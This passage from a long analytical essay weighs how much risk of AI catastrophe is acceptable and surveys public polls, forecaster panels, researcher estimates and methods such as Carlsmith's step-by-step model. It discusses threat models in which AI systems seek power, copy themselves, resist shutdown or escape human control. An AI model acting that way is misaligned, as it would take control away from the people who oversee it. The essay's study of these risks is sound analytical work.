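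A halt would also be imposed without the consent of some people who want AI soon, such as a patient with an incurable disease whose cure it might delay. Failing to provide a treatment is normally less serious than killing someone, so the patient's complaint is weaker than that of people exposed to a catastrophe, but a government that orders a halt owes the patient a justification too. The lack of consent is a good argument for letting public bodies set the limit, and for setting it below what the developers would choose, but it doesn't establish a specific number.

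### What the public would accept

The most relevant survey is Australian. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 people to the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. His article paraphrases the questions:

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% agreed |
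| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delaying it by 50 years | Majority in favour |
| Accepting a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and live 20 years longer | Half refused |

The last answer suggests that the typical respondent's limit is around 1%. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years of life alone would justify a 33% risk, or 15% with a medium discount on the future. People may doubt the promised benefits or think a catastrophe is worse than the deaths it causes, and some may simply dislike the question.

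Supporting a ten-year delay is also far more cautious than Bostrom's reasoning. If superintelligence would end ageing, a ten-year wait would deprive about 7% of people alive today of the chance of a very long life, because they would die before it arrived. The wait would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. Someone who counted only people alive today and treated the catastrophe as extinction should refuse the delay. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned the deaths during the delay, and Noetel's description of the question doesn't mention them.

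The 94% agreement that AI should be as safe as an airliner is weaker evidence, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and their answer doesn't settle what the limit should be. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, but AI has no equivalent of a flight.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll of Americans that the firm Public First ran online for Politico. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, says that in the same poll 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small, and 7% saw none. Asked about a pause in developing more advanced systems, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted to continue. Respondents split more evenly on whether the United States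 should accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, with 43% willing and 37% preferring to take the risk and lead.

In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results may be compatible, because people who choose a pause over carrying on may still prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards. These figures don't show what limit people would set, because a person can be very concerned about a 0.1% risk or resigned to a 10% one.

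No high-quality survey appears to have specified the event, the period and the benefits, then asked people in many countries for the highest probability of AI catastrophe they would accept. The Australian answers are the closest available evidence. They are good evidence that many people want more caution than the economic models support, but weak evidence for any particular number.

### Precaution and the worst case

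Under a precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized the strong versions because regulation creates dangers too. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid building a nuclear plant, but it would also forbid banning the plant if people would burn coal instead.

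In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he defends a narrower version for catastrophes. He argues that governments should take the expected harm of a catastrophe seriously even when it is unlikely, and should count the wider social damage as well as the immediate deaths. They should also pay something extra for safety, like a homeowner who pays $450 a year to insure against an expected loss of $300. When nobody can estimate the probability reliably, special measures against the worst case may still make sense, but Sunstein wants governments to consider what those measures cost and what new risks they create. His principle supports tests, security and perhaps a delay at a lower risk than Jones's equations would. How much lower depends on how much extra governments should pay for safety, which Sunstein leaves to judgement.

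A stricter rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of a halt is slower growth, maximin requires a halt whether the risk of extinction is 10% or one in a trillion.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) thought it absurd to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he imagined someone choosing between a tedious job in New York, where they live, and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires staying in New York. The same reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street, because a car might hit you.

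Humanity could also go extinct after a halt, through a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI might have helped prevent, or through the launch of a secret AI project. Since extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if the risk is 10% with AI and 0.01% without it. If the worst result of a halt is a dictatorship that someone considers worse than extinction, then under maximin that person should build superintelligence first. Compton, by Buck's account, considered extinction worse than dictatorship.

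In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) tries to defend maximin by limiting when it applies. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he reserves it for cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the bad outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The outcomes considered must also be realistic. AI that only made rich people richer might meet these conditions, but AI that could cure a dying person wouldn't, at least for that person, who cares a great deal about the gain. This is similar to Jones's result, which allows a much larger risk for longer lives than for wealth.

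### When tiny risks forbid everything

Counting future generations fully creates a different problem. With about 10^17 people still to come, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction means an expected loss of more than 100 million lives. Almost any activity might have that small a chance of contributing to extinction, and a regulator who added up the expected losses would spend all their time on the least likely disasters.

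Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom wrote it as a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how unlikely the reward is, then raises the reward until its value multiplied by its probability is more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal decides by expected value alone, and his doubts don't grow as fast as the promises, he must hand over the wallet.

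One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon suggested this in 1777 while studying a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is one écu if heads comes up on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss needed. The average prize is infinite in theory, yet nobody would pay much to play. Buffon had a child play 2,048 games, and the average prize was about five écus. He proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men never think about that danger. Under that rule, the game is worth a sensible 6.5 écus.

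Bradley Monton (2019) revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, with a far lower threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He treats the exact threshold as partly a personal matter. Monton would ignore many risks that Kent would forbid, because Kent's limit of 10^-22 a year, which counts future generations, is millions of times below Monton's threshold.

Any such line leads to odd choices close to it. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who can repeatedly trade a chance of extra life for a slightly smaller chance of vastly more. Suppose each trade cuts the chance by a thousandth of its value and multiplies the extra years by ten. Each trade looks worth taking, but someone who accepts them all ends up with almost no chance of any extra life. Someone who follows Buffon must refuse the 9,206th trade,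 because it takes the chance from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below it. Beckstead and Thomas show that every solution is hard to accept, including giving up the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

How people divide a risk causes more trouble in practice. Buffon's example covered a single day. The next table divides a constant risk over ten years into shorter periods.

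| Risk over ten years | Per year | Per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 35,000 |

A government that applied Buffon's line day by day would ignore even a 10% risk of extinction. Buffon's healthy man would be making the same mistake, since a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 31% over ten years. Splitting the risk by cause has a similar effect, because if twenty equally likely causes made up a 0.1% risk of extinction, each would have a probability of only 1 in 20,000. Any rule for ignoring small probabilities therefore has to apply to the total risk from all causes over a whole period, and someone still has to choose that period.

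A total risk of 0.1% over a decade is ten times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability and two trillion times Monton's. Americans wear seat belts even though their yearly chance of dying in a car crash is only about 1 in 9,000. A 0.1% risk is serious even without counting 10^17 future people, because it means 8.2 million expected deaths among people alive today. Yudkowsky himself complained in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that people dismiss arguments with enormous stakes as Pascalian without checking whether the probability is small. Someone can reasonably reject a 0.1% estimate as badly founded, but can't dismiss 0.1%, 1% or 10% as too small to count.

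The problem can return when we ask how much one action changes the risk. Suppose a safety rule lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.999%. Buffon would round that change, 1 in 100,000, to zero. But the rule would save 82,000 lives in expectation, and a thousand such rules would remove a full percentage point of risk.

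## What probabilities do forecasters and researchers give today?

The Forecasting Research Institute has the most usable current forecasts because its questions specify the event, the date and the pace of AI progress to assume. It regularly surveys the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

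Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, again meaning that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

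In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to adopt protective rules.

Experts also had to decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Those who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, while others saw dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics as separate. The definition of catastrophe also excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so the panel's figures are not estimates of p(doom).

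Forecasters think a much smaller disaster is likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the public gives 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expect it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

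### Which scenario looks closer

The same experts also gave forecasts without assuming either scenario: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2% is much nearer to the slow figure than to the rapid one. If a single person held all these views and expected either slow or rapid progress, with nothing in between, they would have to put the chance of rapid progress at about 25%:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%.

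Medians from a large group don't have to fit together like this, so the 25% is only a rough guide to what the panel expected.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

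By the end of 2026, AI was more than an assistant in some kinds of intellectual work. In July, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. In October, OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a Le Monde headline about the collection, "They have annihilated my field of research." The rapid scenario looks closer for cognitive work, but it also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks by 2030, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

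For someone who thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as slow progress, the panel's figures would give 4% by 2050, twice its forecast when it assumed no particular scenario. This corrects only for the experts' underestimate of how fast AI would improve, which doesn't show that they also underestimated how dangerous a very capable AI would be.

### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median answer of four leading models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short explanation. On 10 September the medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

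The AI models' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are more than double the experts' forecasts when no scenario was specified, and slightly above the experts' forecasts assuming rapid AI progress. The models' forecasts differed widely, with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 1.5% by 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%. Each model's forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high assuming that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted.

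AIRO's figures imply a risk of nearly 0.3% a year between 2031 and 2050, almost 30 times the risk in the first 12 months. A threshold based only on the next year's risk would therefore miss nearly all the risk these models predict.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It lists conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another, among the things still to be tested. Questions about catastrophes decades away differ even more from those on which these models have been scored. The models can also find human forecasts online, so their agreement with a human panel is weaker evidence than agreement from a second independent panel would be.

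*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a single question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. The typical answer was about 10%. The paper warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts, so the 241 answers are far from independent.

### The dispute of September 2026

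Few people outside AI had paid attention to numbers like these until 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. His post accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that it drew more than 110 million views.

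Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than in private. If he is right, company leaders' published estimates are lower than the ones they believe. But this is one former employee's account, and he gave no private figures.

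Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman takes that figure from a cryptocurrency news site, so it warrants more caution than Hubinger's, which he posted himself.

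Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before it sold shares to the public. The marketing theory does not easily explain why Hinton and others with nothing to gain from the sale had been giving similar estimates for years. Axios suggested that people inside and outside AI laboratories understood the figure differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders took it as they would a statement from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

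In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), however, doubted in *The problem with P(doom)* that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious discussion of AI regulation. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that by November more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

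### What individual researchers say

Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 10% to 20%, without giving a timeframe. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later described his 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei's words also cover disasters that most people would survive, so his figure for extinction alone could be much lower.

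In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and argues for a pause. His estimate is one of the highest from someone who has worked in government. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to settle the outcome, but he doesn't say that the deaths would come within that time. He says the figure is imprecise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

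Press reports quote warnings, without percentages, from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making AI do what its developers intend and joined the company's board in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his warning that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios quotes him as expecting that if anyone builds superintelligence without more reliable ways of making it do what people intend, humanity will permanently lose control of it and "most people could die". That forecast depends on someone building superintelligence, so it gives no probability for any particular date.

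Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the probability of doom from AI at 99.99%. Axios reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun gives no percentage, so an average can't include his view. Lists of famous people's p(doom) probably lean high because people who think the idea is silly have less reason to give a number.

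In 2023 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. At the end, the median sceptic still put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median worried participant put it at 20%.

### Earlier surveys

People still cite two older sources in arguments about AI risk, but both predate most of the progress described above. In one, a forecasting tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 3%. The superforecasters' figure for extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level or economically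 transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports results from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question with no time limit about the probability of AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another version, which added "within the next 100 years", produced the same median and the often-quoted mean of 14.4%. In both versions, a minority with very high estimates raised the mean far above the median.

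Estimates depend as much on the sample as on the wording of the question. People arriving at a public event at Harvard about AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their answers can't be taken to represent anyone else's.

### Comparing the estimates

Rows with the same letter in this table describe the same kind of event and can be compared, after allowing for differences in date or condition. A dash means the event is too vague, or too different from the others, to compare.

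| Who | Event | By when | Condition | Probability | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | A |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow progress | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | A |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid progress | 1% / 5% / 10% | A |
| AIRO's models, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | A |
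| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | None | 2.13% | A |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% | B |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% | B |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 2036 | None | Over 10% | B |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | 2029 | No regulation or slowdown | 70% | B |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | No date | None | 10–20% | C |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | No date | None | At least 10% | C |
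| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | No date | None | About 50% | C |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | None | 5% (median) | D |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | None | About 10% | D |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 0.12% | E |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 20% | E |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | None | 25% | – |
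| Musk | p(doom), undefined | No date | None | About 20% | – |
| Yampolskiy | p(doom), undefined | No date | None | 99.99% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% | – |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new safety measures | Up to 21.5% for a single risk | – |

The bottom row comes from the survey by the University of Queensland and MIT. Its figures are much higher than the panel's 0.3% by 2030, but it counts any event that causes at least $100 billion in losses. The panel's answers about the smaller disaster in its own survey imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%), so the two surveys may not disagree much. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that even with practical, cost-effective safety measures, the experts gave five of the 24 risks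 a probability above 10% and all of them a probability above 5%.

Hubinger and the panel disagree. His 10% in ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. The panel's 5% by 2050 with rapid progress is about 0.2% a year, a fifth as much, and it also includes disasters that most people would survive. In 2022 superforecasters thought a catastrophe was five to six times as likely as extinction. If the same ratio held for the panel, its 5% would mean an extinction risk of just under 1% by 2050, and Hubinger's yearly figure would be nearly 30 times the panel's yearly risk of extinction.

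Different views about how fast AI will advance can't explain all of that disagreement, because the panel's 5% already assumes that AI will match the best humans by 2030. Much of the rest must be about whether AI that capable would escape control, and whether people would stop it in time. Hubinger's access to unreleased systems and full-time work on the problem are a reason to take his estimate seriously, but people who already fear extinction are more likely to choose a job like his.

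Hubinger may be closer to AI researchers in general than to the median expert. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

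## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated at all?

Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk of extinction nearly 30 times as high as the expert panel's figures suggest. If Hubinger and the panel were forecasting rain, we could decide whom to believe by checking how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such check exists for extinction, and that governments should leave these numbers out of their decisions.

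### No record, no theory, no score

There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so people have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons don't help us estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the two main sources of uncertainty.

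A forecaster might instead calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a civilisation-ending asteroid without having seen one hit. They can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

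That leaves the forecaster's judgement, backed by their track record. A good record of predicting elections wouldn't make someone's forecast of aliens landing next year credible, and Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

They also show that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. To be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

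Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to academics or companies making them. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone's hunch is not such a reason. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, more bluntly calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

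Harford's objection is different and would apply even to an accurate number. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They could have been exactly right and still made bad decisions, because they hadn't asked whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk of an AI catastrophe was 10% would still not know whether to guard against engineered pathogens or against AI systems that resist being shut down.

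### Refusing to give a number

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. He points out in an interview that congressional hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to matter (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Stating a number at least lets other people see where they disagree.

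People can often make a decision by judging whether a risk is above or below some threshold, without estimating the risk itself. Suppose the US government turns down a $10 billion research programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the programme would pay for itself at any risk above 1 in 34,000. Officials who reject it may never have thought about probability, but unless they doubt that the research would work, they are acting as if the risk were lower than that.

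Narayanan and Kapoor's case against probability estimates is much stronger than their case against restricting AI development. They want governments to choose policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions, which they say would probably raise existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and thought that good policies should help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But AI developers may be exposing everyone to a danger they never agreed to, so it isn't obvious that only the regulator bears that burden.

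Another commenter pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't remove. We can ask how likely an asteroid disaster is if people do nothing, but AI companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of selling them. Someone who says 10% may or may not be counting on the safety work that a new law would require. Forecasters can partly fix this by stating their assumptions, as Williams did when he gave 70% assuming no regulation or slowdown.

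Scoring is also easier than the thought experiment suggests, since it requires a hundred million forecasts only because it mixes rare events with common ones. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, they have probably exaggerated, since a true 1% would leave only a 5% chance of that result. In 2024 Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests people on low probabilities with known answers. The early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others. Such tests can identify people who say 1% when they should say one in a million, but they can't show that someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning is also good at estimating deaths from superintelligence.

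Smaller AI disasters are a closer test. The AI forecasters in AIRO predict a range of losses, starting at about a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford sees this as a strength of the project because we can observe such losses and might learn something about larger ones from them. Scientists extrapolate from small asteroids to big ones in the same way. Extrapolation works for AI only if large disasters come about in roughly the same way as small ones, which is plausible for cyberattacks but doubtful for an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

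### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters who want more than a hunch usually break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one assuming all the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which concerns AI systems that can plan and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business and persuasion.

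| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
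| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Small changes in the step probabilities are enough to do that. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives a total of 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%, a difference of more than sixfold. Few people could say whether their probability for one of these steps should be 40% or 50%.

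The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the question through what they call survival stories. As Kate Vredenburgh explains in a commentary on their article, they assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it. They find four routes to safety. AI might hit a technical limit before it becomes dangerous, people might ban it, its goals might turn out to be compatible with our survival, or people might reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the others have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

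Carlsmith's six steps describe roughly the same four failures in different words. His 65% for the first step, for example, leaves 35% for a technical limit or a delay past 2070. Someone with consistent beliefs would therefore get about the same answer from either list. But a cautious person who gives any bold claim about the future a 40% probability would not. On Carlsmith's list, the bold claims are steps towards disaster, so this person would put the risk at 0.4^6, or 0.4%. On the other list, they are ways of being rescued, each with a 60% chance of failing, so the same person would put the risk at 0.6^4, or 13%, which is about 30 times as high.

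The number of steps matters too. The next table gives the total when a person assigns the same probability to every step.

| Number of steps | 70% each | 80% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 7% | 28% |

Splitting one step into two shouldn't change the overall probability. A step with an 80% probability should become two steps of about 89% each. People who don't raise the probabilities enough when they add steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles has shown that he is hard to beat, so his chance of clearing the fifth should be well above 50%.

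Correlation does the same thing to the routes to safety. Suppose again that each of the four has a 50% chance of working, but this time because we don't know whether we live in an easy world, where each works 90% of the time, or a hard one, where each works 10% of the time. The probability that all four fail is then

0.5 × 0.1^4 + 0.5 × 0.9^4 = 33%,

compared with 6% if they were independent. The routes could easily be correlated, since a race between companies makes a ban less likely and also leaves less time for safety research. Conditional probabilities handle this in principle, but then whoever gives the fourth number has to imagine a world in which the other three routes have already failed.

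Vredenburgh objects that one success may not be enough. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes a sudden takeover from harm that builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military, weakening each until a shock makes them all collapse. The 2008 financial crisis built up in this way. AI could cause such harm without ever becoming superintelligent, so a technical limit wouldn't make us safe. If a 5% risk of this kind remained after any success, the 6% in the first example would become 11%.

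Some forecasters give each probability as a range instead of a single number. Bates did this in a competition essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, and put the best estimate at about 1.6%, arguing that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. When several uncertain numbers are multiplied, most combinations give a small risk and a few give a very large one, so Bates considers the average misleading. But the average is usually the right number for deciding what to do. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, someone who doesn't know which is correct faces an overall risk of 5.1%, about 50 times the more likely figure.

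### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 sceptics about AI risk and 11 concerned experts together for eight weeks. The project tested whether the two groups disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other, in which case a long conversation should bring them closer. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and the researchers expected the concerned participants to put it above 10%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view.

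The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the typical pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics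 gave this finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Most questions about AI's abilities or its effect on the economy in the next few years made little difference to either side.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

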